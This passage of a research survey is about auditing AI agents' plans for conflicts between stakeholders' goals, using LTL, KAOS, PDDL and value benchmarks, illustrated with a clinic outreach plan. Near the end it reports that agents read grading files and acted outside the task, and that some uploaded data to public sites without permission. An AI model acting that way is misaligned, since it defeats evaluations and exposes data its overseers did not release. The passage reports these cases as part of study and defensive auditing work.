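Ma and colleagues improved the result by splitting the translation into two steps. The language model first breaks the sentence into a tree, with operators such as "always" and "until" at the branches and basic facts at the leaves. A conventional program then turns the tree into a formula by fixed rules. Accuracy rose to 88.4% with GPT-4o, and from 34.8% to 86.6% with DeepSeek-V3. People who don't read LTL can also inspect the tree. The test left out requirements with explicit deadlines, which ordinary LTL cannot express, so the accuracy figures don't cover a clinic goal such as "within three days".

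Newer models do much better without such help, except on one kind of requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. Requirements with a clear trigger and response were usually right. The two worst results both came from rules about who may do what, or when:

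| Requirement | Correct formulas | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override is allowed, except under two conditions. | 5 of 30 | The formula permits the override in the normal case but never forbids it in the exceptions. |
| Only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. | 8 of 30 | The formula covers the speaker or the listeners, but not both. |

Four of the six models failed all five attempts at the override requirement.

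Confidentiality rules often have this form. "Staff may tell relatives about an appointment only if the patient consents" should become □(¬Consent → ¬Disclose). A model that makes the override error would write □(Consent → Allowed), where Allowed means staff may tell the relative. If a patient never consents, this formula is true whatever the agent discloses, so plan A passes.

The test covered only fifteen requirements, and stronger models have come out since. But an auditor can guard against this error with little effort by writing one trace that the goal should forbid, such as a call to a relative without consent, and checking that the trace violates the formula.

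Another safeguard is to translate the same sentence into a formula several times. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) test this on safety requirements for dialysis machines. A solver checks whether the translations are equivalent. If they are not, the requirement is probably ambiguous and needs clarifying. Once the formulas are settled, the solver checks them for contradictions and safety violations.

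It matters that the solver compares meanings rather than wording. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model, but its formulas also varied the most from run to run, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Agreement between translations is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because five translations could all contain the same error. The override error, for example, recurred across models.

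*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis et al., 2026) goes further and uses a consistency checker to correct the translations. Small language models write the formulas, the checker traces the source of any conflicts, and the tool revises the formulas until none remain. This works well if a contradiction is a translation mistake, but in an audit it may be a real disagreement. If a relative asks to be told everything and the patient refuses, revising the formulas until they are consistent will hide the conflict the auditor is looking for.

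### QUARE's five agents

Some systems use language models to find the conflicts as well as write the goals. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, describe one that starts from a short project description and ends with a KAOS model:

1. Five agents read the description and write requirements. Each has instructions to look after one concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness (which includes privacy) or responsibility. All five run on GPT-4o mini and differ only in their prompts.
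2. A program computes an embedding for each requirement and compares every pair. It flags pairs whose similarity is above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum.
3. A language model classifies each flagged pair as redundant, as competing for a limited resource, or as logically incompatible.
4. The agents negotiate for up to three rounds. In each round, one agent makes a proposal, the others object, and a moderator tries to combine their views.
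5. A program merges near-duplicates and links the remaining requirements into a goal model. It settles any leftover conflicts by priority weights, which are equal unless somebody changes them.
6. A final stage checks the model's structure and compares the requirements with industry standards.

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that has to combine data from several sensors. The safety agent allows 500 milliseconds for this, to leave time for a thorough check, while the efficiency agent allows only 30. The two requirements have a similarity of 0.91, so the program flags them. After three rounds, the agents settle on a fast path that takes at most 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases. When something looks wrong, a slower check runs in the background while the car keeps planning with the fast result. This is a sensible solution because it mostly satisfies both requirements.

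Cheng and colleagues compared QUARE with two earlier multi-agent systems, MARE and iReDev, on five projects, including a cash machine and a library. They had to rebuild MARE and iReDev because neither has public code.

| | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements per project | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Share of detected conflicts resolved | 66.7% | 46.7% | 25.0% |

QUARE resolved a smaller share of the conflicts it detected than MARE did, but it detected 3.2 times as many. On these averages, for every 100 conflicts that MARE detects, it resolves about 67, while QUARE detects 320 and resolves 80. QUARE therefore resolves slightly more conflicts but leaves 240 open, compared with about 33 for MARE. Cheng and colleagues argue that it is better to show people an open conflict than to hide it, which is right for an audit if the conflicts are real.

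Nobody knows whether they are. The five projects have no list of true conflicts, so the researchers could not measure how many of QUARE's detections were false alarms or how many conflicts it missed. A system that flagged pairs at random could also detect 3.2 times as many. The other scores don't fill this gap:

- QUARE preserved 100% of the requirements' meaning during negotiation. But that stage only attaches notes to the requirements and does not rewrite them, so no other score was possible.
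- All three systems got a perfect score for logical consistency, even though QUARE's agents had left three quarters of their conflicts unresolved. The score looks for clashing numbers and yes-or-no values in the final requirements, and it did not distinguish between the systems.
- QUARE covered 98.2% of the relevant clauses in safety and security standards, compared with about 48% for the others. A language model judged this, and it counted partly satisfied clauses as covered. Only QUARE has a stage that looks the clauses up.

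In *ArgRE*, a follow-up to QUARE, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe QUARE's conflict resolution as heuristic and replace it with formal argumentation. Each proposal, objection and revision becomes an argument that can attack others. A program accepts every argument that has no attackers, and every argument whose attackers are all defeated by accepted arguments. Evaluators rated the resulting justifications at 4.32, compared with 3.07 for the heuristic version.

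The clearer record would help an auditor, but the formal step is less decisive than it seems. A revision attacks both the original proposal and the objection to it, so the last revision in an exchange wins unless an agent objects again. The program can show that nobody objected to the revision, but not that the revision was fair to whoever lost.

### Conflicts that a similarity filter misses

QUARE's filter relies on conflicting requirements resembling each other. The two requirements in the sensor example do, because both limit the time for the same operation. But they are compatible as written, since a car that combines its data in 25 milliseconds satisfies both. They conflict only because a thorough check takes longer than 30 milliseconds, a domain property missing from both.

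When a conflict depends on a domain property, the two goals may have very little wording in common. Compare these three statements:

- The agent phones a relative after a missed appointment.
- The agent phones a relative after a cancelled appointment.
- Nobody discloses health information without the patient's consent.

The first two are nearly identical and compatible. The first and third share almost no words, but they conflict for patients who never consent, because telling a relative about an appointment discloses health information. If their similarity is below 0.85, the language model that classifies pairs never receives them together.

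A different threshold would not solve this. Cheng and colleagues tried five thresholds on the self-driving car. Those below 0.80 produced too many false positives, and those above 0.90 missed real conflicts. A threshold low enough to include the first and third statements would also include many harmless pairs. One of QUARE's agents might still notice the clash while criticising another's proposal, but the paper does not report how often this happens.

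Even without a filter, comparing goals in pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more goals. For example, the dressing robot can follow any two of its three rules about a patient's fall, but not all three. A solver that receives the whole set detects this conflict.

The filter also saves little work, because 35 requirements form only 595 pairs and a current language model can easily check each one. It would be better to ask the model, for each action, what other people will learn or lose as a result. For the phone call, it might answer "the relative learns that the patient had an appointment". This wording is much closer to that of the patients' goal, and the answer gives the auditor a domain property to confirm and add to the goal model.

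### Language models as conflict detectors

Without a filter, the result depends on how well a language model recognises conflicts. The available measurements are discouraging, although they don't isolate conflicts. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well unmodified models find quality problems in requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 had a median F1 score of 0.40. F1 combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real problems that the model reports, so a model would score 0.40 if both shares were 40%.

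There were several kinds of problems, and newer models may do better. The variation between runs is more useful to an auditor. The same model's score ranged from about 0.17 to 0.57, so a single run that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

A model that does well at other tasks, such as extracting goals with 98.7% accuracy, may still be poor at noticing that two goals conflict. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on five tasks, from sorting user feedback to linking project documents. Performance depended strongly on the task, and no model was best at all five. Conflict detection was not one of the tasks.

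Other researchers train smaller models specifically to detect conflicts. *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) uses such a model to classify pairs of requirement sentences. This avoids relying on a general model's judgment, but a classifier that compares only two sentences at a time cannot detect a three-way conflict like the dressing robot's.

Hall and Eiers use the more promising arrangement, in which a language model translates goals into formulas and a solver detects conflicts between them. The solver gives the same answer every time and can handle any number of goals together. Its main weakness is that it can use only the facts that somebody has written down, but language models are good at suggesting missing ones. The auditor then has to review formulas and domain properties, which is easier than reviewing a model's unexplained verdict that two goals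 conflict.

### Proposing boundary conditions and obstacles

Language models could also suggest the circumstances in which goals fail. No published work seems to measure how well they propose boundary conditions or obstacles. In the closest work, by Bennaceur and colleagues, a search program found failures of the pedestrian detector, and engineers turned them into obstacles.

Some evidence suggests that language models often leave out errors and unusual cases when nobody asks for obstacles. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) used an existing tool, AgileGen, to write 22 specifications from one description of a children's history app. About 73% ignored most errors and unusual cases, such as a child pressing "start" without selecting anything. In 64%, similar scenarios had inconsistent starting conditions. For example, one might require the child to finish a tutorial first while another did not.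 The team then generated 22 applications from a single specification, and eight of them stopped responding properly when a progress bar went past 100%.

A direct request would probably produce better results, and wrong suggestions for boundary conditions would do little harm because a solver can test each one against the three requirements in the definition and discard the failures. For a handful of goals, this usually takes seconds. A language model might also suggest more readable boundary conditions than the search programs do, such as "The patient misses an appointment and never consents."

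Suggested obstacles are harder to verify. A solver can confirm that an obstacle defeats a goal, but only by using domain properties, which the same language model may have written. If the model writes a false property, such as that the clinic's letters always show the sender's name, it can also suggest an obstacle that depends on that property, and the solver will accept it.

Neither test shows what the model failed to suggest. To measure that, researchers could give language models specifications whose boundary conditions are already known and count how many the models find. The mine pump would be a poor choice because its boundary condition appears in many published papers and probably in the models' training data. New specifications would be a fairer test, and the boundary conditions found by the existing search programs could serve as the reference.

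## Auditing an AI-generated plan from start to finish

An audit starts by identifying the people a plan affects and ends with a decision by someone who can speak for them. The table shows the whole procedure for plan A. Suppose the agent submits this plan: "Find an emergency contact for each patient who missed an appointment. Call the contact and let them know."

| Step | Input | Output for plan A | Possible error |
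|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the stakeholders' goals | the clinic's instruction, and interviews with staff and patients | the clinic's goal and the patients' goal | Nobody asks the patients. |
| 2. Recover the plan's subgoals | the agent's two sentences | three subgoals, one of them unstated | "Let them know" becomes "call". |
| 3. State the domain properties | what people know about the clinic | Telling a relative discloses health information. | Staff treat naming a contact as consent. |
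| 4. Check that the subgoals suffice | the goals, subgoals and domain properties | The plan guarantees the clinic's goal but not the patients'. | The auditor takes it for granted that relatives pass messages on. |
| 5. Search for boundary conditions and obstacles | the same formulas | one boundary condition and three obstacles | The search misses a condition, or returns one that explains nothing. |
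| 6. Rank the findings | the findings, and facts about the patients | The disclosure comes first. | Frequency counts for more than harm. |
| 7. Ask a person | the main findings and possible repairs | a revised plan | The person doesn't see what the patients would lose. |

A mistake in step 1 does the most damage because no later step can reveal a missing goal. One safeguard is to list everyone the plan mentions or contacts, here the patients and their relatives, and ask what each of them would want.

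In step 2, the agent's two sentences become two subgoals, and the auditor has to add a third:

- □(Missed → ◇Number): after a missed appointment, the agent eventually finds the contact's number.
- □(Number → ◇Tell): once it has the number, it eventually tells the contact about the appointment.
- □(Tell → ◇Reached): once the contact knows, the message eventually reaches the patient.

A language model can draft this list, but its drafts contain enough errors that the auditor should compare each formula with the agent's own words. If the second formula covers the call but not what the agent tells the contact, nothing in the model leads to a disclosure.

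Step 3 supplies □(Tell → Disclose). Staff may also suggest a false property, for example that every patient who names an emergency contact consents to calls like this one. Many people name a contact for emergencies only. If the auditor accepts the property, the conflict disappears from the model, so someone who represents the patients should confirm any property that mentions consent.

In step 4, a program checks whether the subgoals and domain properties entail both goals. They entail the clinic's goal, because the three subgoals form a chain from the missed appointment to the patient. They don't entail the patients' goal, and the program can return this trace, in which the patient never consents:

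| State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Every later state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Number | Tell, Disclose | Reached | nothing |

The trace proves only that plan A allows a disclosure. A vaguer plan, such as "contact the patient somehow", would fail the same check, but the auditor could repair it by adding a restriction. Step 5 shows that plan A is worse. Its boundary condition is again ◇(Missed ∧ □¬Consent), so the plan requires the disclosure for a patient who never consents. The auditor finds the obstacles by taking the subgoals one at a time. The file may contain no number, the number may now belong to a stranger, and the contact may forget the message.

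Asking which consequences the clinic could undo helps with step 6. If a contact forgets the message, the clinic can still send a letter the following week, but it can't undo a disclosure to a relative. The disclosure to relatives therefore comes first, followed by the disclosure to strangers, which is just as permanent but probably affects fewer patients.

The person in step 7 should see the finding in plain words, along with an alternative: "Plan A tells relatives about missed appointments even if the patient has never agreed to this. Should the agent send these patients a letter instead?" A busy manager asked only to approve the outreach plan would probably say yes.

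### Auditing the repair

Suppose the manager and a patient representative decide that the agent should call the contact if the patient consents, and send a letter otherwise. The first half of this plan is □((Missed ∧ Consent) → ◇Tell). The revised plan removes the original boundary condition, but the auditor repeats the steps because the plan has changed.

This time, a receptionist mentions that the agent gets its list of missed appointments at the end of the day. The call therefore always comes later than the missed appointment, which gives a new domain property, □(Missed → ¬Tell). With this property, the repaired plan has a boundary condition of its own:

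◇(Missed ∧ Consent ∧ ○□¬Consent).

The patient consents at the time of the missed appointment, then withdraws consent for good before the agent calls. The plan still requires the call. Two different subgoals avoid this:

- □(Missed → ◇(Letter ∨ Tell)): after a missed appointment, the agent eventually sends a letter or tells the contact.
- □(Tell → Consent): the agent tells the contact only while the patient consents.

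The agent can always satisfy both subgoals by sending a letter. If letters and messages arrive, the subgoals entail the clinic's goal. They also entail the patients' goal if only the call can disclose anything. A housemate opening the letter would make that assumption false, so the auditor adds this to the list of obstacles.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

Other ways to check a plan take less of people's time than this procedure. The quickest is to ask a language model whether the plan is acceptable.

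*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* compares two ways of using LLMs to decide whether a plan is valid. The LLM either gives a verdict directly or translates the plan for a model checker to verify formally. The comparison uses a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark for planning and reasoning about change.

| Model and method | Correct, of the verdicts given | Plans with no verdict |
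|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 52.1% | 34.6% |

GPT-5 with the model checker judged 89% of the plans correctly, counting a missing verdict as a failure, but took three times as long as judging directly. The paper still favours formal verification, because a verdict without it comes with no guarantee. However, the guarantee applies only to the translated plan, and some of GPT-5's translations passed the model checker without fully reflecting what the original plan was meant to do.

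Most of the errors were rejections of valid plans, which take up an auditor's time but don't let anything harmful through. When GPT-5 and the model checker accepted a plan, it was valid 99.4% of the time, nearly the same rate as with direct judging.

These results provide little evidence about value conflicts. Each PlanBench problem states the goal and describes what every action requires and changes, so steps 1 and 3 are already done and the models only had to apply the rules. Language models' low scores at finding problems in requirements are a more relevant warning.

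A current model would very probably flag plan A, because health privacy is a familiar issue. It is less likely to detect a conflict that depends on a local fact, such as that the clinic's name reveals the patient's condition. Direct judging takes so little effort that an auditor should use it anyway, but only to stop plans. An objection gives the auditor something specific to investigate, but an approval doesn't list the goals and facts that the model took into account.

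### Translating the plan for a verifier

Another approach is to describe the task in PDDL and run a plan verifier. The verifier in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) counts a plan as valid only if each action parses, each action's preconditions hold in the current state, and the goal holds in the final state.

In PDDL, the call in plan A might look like this:

| Part | Content |
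|---|---|
| Precondition | The agent has the contact's number. |
| Effects | The contact hears about the appointment. Health information is disclosed. |
| Goal of the task | The patient has heard from the clinic. |

Plan A passes all three checks once a further action for passing the message on is added. The model includes the disclosure, but none of the checks test for it. If the auditor adds consent as a precondition of the call, plan A fails the second check for any patient who has not consented. If the auditor instead adds "no disclosure without consent" to the goal, the plan fails the third check.

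The precondition is safer because the third check covers only the final state. An agent could decrypt a patient's file, copy it and encrypt it again, and the plan would still satisfy a goal that only requires the file to be encrypted at the end.

A plan can pass a verifier and still fail to do what somebody asked for in prose. *PDDLCoder* (2026), a system that uses language models to write PDDL, therefore handles three kinds of failure separately: descriptions with syntax errors, those with no solution, and those whose solutions conflict with the meaning of the task. Its evaluation tests for the third kind by running the final plan in a task simulation that the system has not seen. A clinic has no such simulation of its patients' families, so it would have to rely on people to notice when a plan conflicts with what was asked for.

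Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, surveyed about 80 papers and technical reports on language models that write planning descriptions. They conclude that describing the possible actions is harder than describing a particular task. If an organization's agent has a fixed set of tools, its staff can do the harder part themselves by describing each tool once, including what it discloses and to whom. A language model then only has to describe each new task.

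### Sets of goals that no plan can satisfy

A verifier tests a single plan, whereas *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) analyzes all possible plans for a task to find which goals exclude one another. The result is a list of minimal unsolvable goal subsets. No plan can achieve all the goals in such a subset, but if any one goal is dropped, some plan achieves the rest.

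*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example in which two trucks, each with three units of fuel, deliver five packages. The user has 11 wishes, including deliveries and preferences such as using the same truck for two packages. The analysis finds ten minimal unsolvable subsets of these wishes. Five are pairs, four contain three wishes, and one contains four, so an auditor who compared wishes only two at a time would miss half of the conflicts.

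The clinic could apply this to a patient who has no phone and has not consented to calls to relatives. Suppose a letter takes two days. The wishes are:

- The patient hears from the clinic today.
- Nobody discloses health information without consent.
- The file contains a note of every contact attempt.

The first two form a minimal unsolvable subset, which does not include the note. The clinic can therefore see that no plan would give this patient both speed and confidentiality, so it has to give up one of them.

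The method can also locate the source of a conflict, because a wish can be about the actions a plan uses. The wishes "the plan calls the relative" and "nobody discloses health information without consent" cannot both be satisfied. The confidentiality wish can be satisfied together with "the patient eventually hears from the clinic", so the conflict again comes from plan A.

The analysis has two limitations. It starts from one known situation, such as a particular patient who hasn't given consent, so it doesn't produce a boundary condition that covers other patients. It also assumes that actions always have their listed effects, so it doesn't account for relatives who forget things. The first limitation matters little for an agent about to act on one patient's file, because the clinic can repeat the analysis for each patient.

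Long lists of conflicts are harder to deal with. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts among them. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. About half of the participants could ask questions in their own words, with a language model translating between them and the conflict analysis. The others chose from fixed questions and got template answers.

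| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who found a best plan | 15% | 14% |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, although the people with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Most people did not find the best compromise within 15 minutes, even though the conflict analysis behind the answers was exact and the preferences were numerical. In step 7 of the audit, the auditor should therefore give the decision-maker a few important conflicts instead of the whole list, and should not assume that someone who is satisfied with an explanation has made a good decision.

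The language model identified the question correctly in 91 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers switched off the part that turns new goals into formulas, so everyone would solve the same task. The study therefore doesn't show how well people could add a missing goal, such as the patients' goal, during the conversation.

The four approaches compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | Result for plan A |
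|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | the plan and a prompt | whatever the model notices | probably an objection, without a list of assumptions |
| PDDL and a verifier | actions, a starting state and a goal | broken preconditions and unachieved goals | passes, unless someone has added consent |
| Minimal unsolvable subsets | the same, plus a list of wishes | wishes that no plan can satisfy together | a conflict for each patient without consent |
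| Goal-conflict audit | goals, subgoals and domain properties | circumstances in which the plan and a goal clash | a conflict for every patient who never consents |

The last three all require someone to state the patients' goal and the fact that the call discloses information. Once an auditor has both, the choice of formal method matters less. Minimal unsolvable subsets suit a clinic that already has a PDDL description of its agent's tools, while the goal-conflict audit is better for approving a plan that will apply to many patients.

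### A planner that weighs values

Developers can also make the planner consider values from the start instead of checking its plan afterwards. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ValuePlanner, an agent that decides for itself what to do in a simulated home. It has seven values, including achievement, hedonism and stewardship (looking after the home), with weights that set how much each matters.

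A language model proposes a list of subgoals, and a second prompt critiques how well they serve the weighted values. A conventional planner then uses a PDDL description of the home to find actions for each subgoal. If the planner proves that a subgoal is unreachable, the language model has to revise it.

Over ten scenarios, ValuePlanner had an average value gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other agents. But its priorities were no easier to infer from its behaviour. When a language model inferred each agent's weights this way, the match with the true weights was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the others. A language model also judged the value gain. In a small study, the preferences of 13 participants agreed well with the model's judgments.

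The team also examined where values conflict. A typical subgoal served either hedonism, such as playing a game, or stewardship, such as cleaning the kitchen. Across whole plans, giving one value more weight led to less of the other. "Play a game" and "clean the kitchen" do not contradict each other, so a check for conflicts among subgoals would find nothing. The trade-off lies in which subgoals the agent chooses, presumably because time spent on games leaves less for cleaning. An auditor can see this kind of conflict only by comparing the plan with other plans.

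ValuePlanner's scoring would be a poor fit for the clinic because the patients' goal is a limit on what the clinic may do, and a weighted sum can't express such a limit. The scoring multiplies each gain or loss by a weight and adds the results, so a large enough gain in one value can offset a loss in another. Suppose prompt contact has a weight of 0.6 and confidentiality 0.4. If the call gains 5 points for promptness and loses 4 for confidentiality, it scores 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. A letter that gains 2 points for promptness and loses nothing scores 1.2, so the agent makes the call.

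The agent is also alone in the simulated home, so Zhang and colleagues left out or merged the values that concern other people. All the conflicts are between one agent's own values. This is a reasonable place to start, but it avoids the main difficulty in the clinic, where a choice that benefits somebody else leaves the patients worse off.

### Values in answers and in actions

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a clinic still needs to audit plans even if it chooses a model that gives the right answers about confidentiality. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task sets two values against each other without mentioning the conflict, so the conflict emerges only as the agent works, much as it does with plan A. A language model scores each run against a list of observable behaviours that psychologists have checked.

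The researchers presented four models with the same conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. The models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats, so a model's multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what it will do as an agent.

The harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, also affected the results. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses and compared their scores for 93 combinations of model and value. In 74% of these, the score varied by more than one point between harnesses, and in 26% by more than two. By comparison, the average scores of model families differed by only 0.33 to 1.25 points. If the clinic moves its agent to a new harness, it should not assume that earlier tests still apply, even with the same model.

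Privacy's low rank among 14 everyday values probably shouldn't alarm the clinic. It came last for ten of the 14 models. The paper places it in the bottom two for all of them, although its results table has it twelfth for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The values come from the Life Values Inventory, a questionnaire in which "privacy" means having time alone, so a low rank doesn't suggest that an agent will reveal medical secrets. To avoid this kind of misreading, an auditor needs to restate a value as a goal before using a score for it.

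Dong and colleagues also tried to change how three models ranked five moral values. An instruction in the prompt put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the intended position, compared with 3.7 for a "skill", a set of instructions that the harness loads. The comparison somewhat favours skills because it uses the best of three harnesses for each model. Even so, the low figure for prompts is a reason not to rely on a line such as "respect confidentiality" in the agent's instructions.

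### Unpredictable agents

*4D-ARE* questions whether goal-oriented methods suit probabilistic agents. It also argues that these methods treat obstacles as exceptions, while the specification of an agent built on a language model needs to include, as a primary part, a list of things the agent must not do. It draws on a pilot at a bank and leaves rigorous evaluation to later work.

KAOS can already express prohibitions as avoid goals. Language models are unpredictable, which is a reason to check each plan individually. If an agent proposes a call to a relative in one task out of 20, an auditor who reads ten of its plans has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of seeing no such call, and might approve the agent on that basis. Checking every plan before the agent carries it out avoids this risk.

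This means the auditor has to audit every plan, which takes more work. Most of that work goes into the stakeholders' goals and the domain properties, though, and the clinic can reuse both. For a new plan, the auditor only has to recover the subgoals and look for facts that the existing properties don't cover.

### Conflicts that arise during execution

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) argue that preparation cannot remove every conflict. Designers can often resolve contradictions between rules in advance, but other conflicts depend on the situation: two duties compete for the same time or fuel, one action makes another impossible, or the agent doesn't know enough to tell which rule applies.

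In one scenario, an autonomous ship has urgent orders to return to base when it detects that a sailor has fallen overboard. It can turn back and search, but only until its fuel runs low. Under a policy that weighs the value of a rescue against that of returning on time, the ship sometimes abandons a sailor it has already spotted, which most people would find unacceptable. In 1,000 simulated cases, a policy under which the ship never leaves a sailor it has spotted performed almost as well on both measures.

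An auditor could have found this conflict before the voyage. "A sailor is overboard, the ship has urgent orders and fuel is low" is a boundary condition, which an auditor can identify without knowing when it will occur. The designers could also have decided beforehand what the ship should do about a sailor in sight. Jones and colleagues did not ask people what they would decide in such cases, but an auditor would do so in step 7.

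Another scenario is harder to audit. The ship can protect only one of four merchant vessels from pirates, and according to a recent memo, more vessels now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. If the plan relies on calculations made before the memo, the ship will go to vessels that no longer need protection. Similarly, a relative might call the clinic to say that the patient is in hospital, a fact that nobody included in the model.

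The audit can still help if the agent keeps its results. The agent can monitor the domain properties as assumptions and treat the boundary conditions as situations in which to stop. When an assumption fails, the agent should pause any action it cannot undo and ask for a new audit. This works for a clinic, where a letter can wait a day, but there is no time for a new audit when a ship has a sailor in the water. The objection is therefore much stronger for agents that must act within minutes.

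Some conflicts that surface during execution start earlier. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 ways AI agents' work can go wrong. It assigns conflicting goals to the planning phase and conflicts between agents to the execution phase. It also demonstrates, on one programming agent, a system that tries to trace a failed action back to the faulty reasoning behind it. For a request such as a cheap and fast ticket, it describes a method in which the agent settles the trade-off while working out the details. That is fine if one person wants both things, but if the clinic wants speed and the patients want confidentiality, the agent shouldn't decide alone.

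### Agents that depart from the written plan

Auditing a written plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it, and agents often depart from their declared plans. The agent's log may not reveal this. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that a log records the agent's actions one at a time. If the agent runs a script, the log records only the command, not the files the script reads or the computers it contacts.

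The tool runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its activity at the operating-system level, including every program started, file opened and computer contacted. The evaluation covered 77 tasks, each run three times with each of three language models. Even when all three runs of a task passed its tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%.

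They also describe two incidents that OpenAI disclosed from September 2026 onwards. In one, an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public website without permission because its browser tool needed an address to cite. In the other, several agents had instructions to use only local files, but a fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. Like the call to the relative, each upload was a harmful means to an acceptable end. An auditor who had approved "share the spreadsheet locally" would not have expected the public upload.

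Bühler and colleagues separate obligations, which an agent should fulfil by the end of a run, from prohibitions, which a single action can break. These correspond to "achieve" goals and "avoid" goals. The clinic can wait until the end of the week to check whether every patient has had a letter, but it has to act before the call to protect confidentiality.

The best reply to this objection is to enforce avoid goals outside the agent. The clinic's phone system could refuse to connect the agent to a relative unless the patient's record shows consent, in a field the agent cannot edit. The audit determines which restrictions the tools need, and the tools apply them whatever the agent plans. This doesn't work for every value, because a phone system can't check whether the agent is tactful, for example. It also covers only the channels somebody has thought to restrict.

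### The missing end-to-end test

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that ran goal-conflict analysis on AI-generated plans from start to finish and measured how well it worked. The search did not cover other publications, so such a study may exist. The nearest work covers parts of the procedure:

- Bennaceur and colleagues use KAOS obstacles for the failures of a trained pedestrian detector, which doesn't write plans.
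- Cheng and colleagues look for conflicts among requirements that language models write, before any plan exists.
- *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* checks whether plans are valid, without regard to other people's goals.
- Fouilhé and colleagues compute conflicts exactly, but for a conventional planner and a fixed list of goals.

Researchers could run the missing test with existing material. Agent-ValueBench contains thousands of tasks, each with a hidden conflict and a reference run for each side. The researchers would first have to restate each pair of values as goals belonging to particular people, because the benchmark's conflicts are between values in questionnaires and not between a clinic and its patients. Several agents would write plans for a sample of these tasks, and people who had not seen the audit would mark the plans that sacrifice one of the values. The researchers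 would then give the plans to an auditor and to a language model that judges them directly, and count the missed conflicts, false alarms and hours of work for each.
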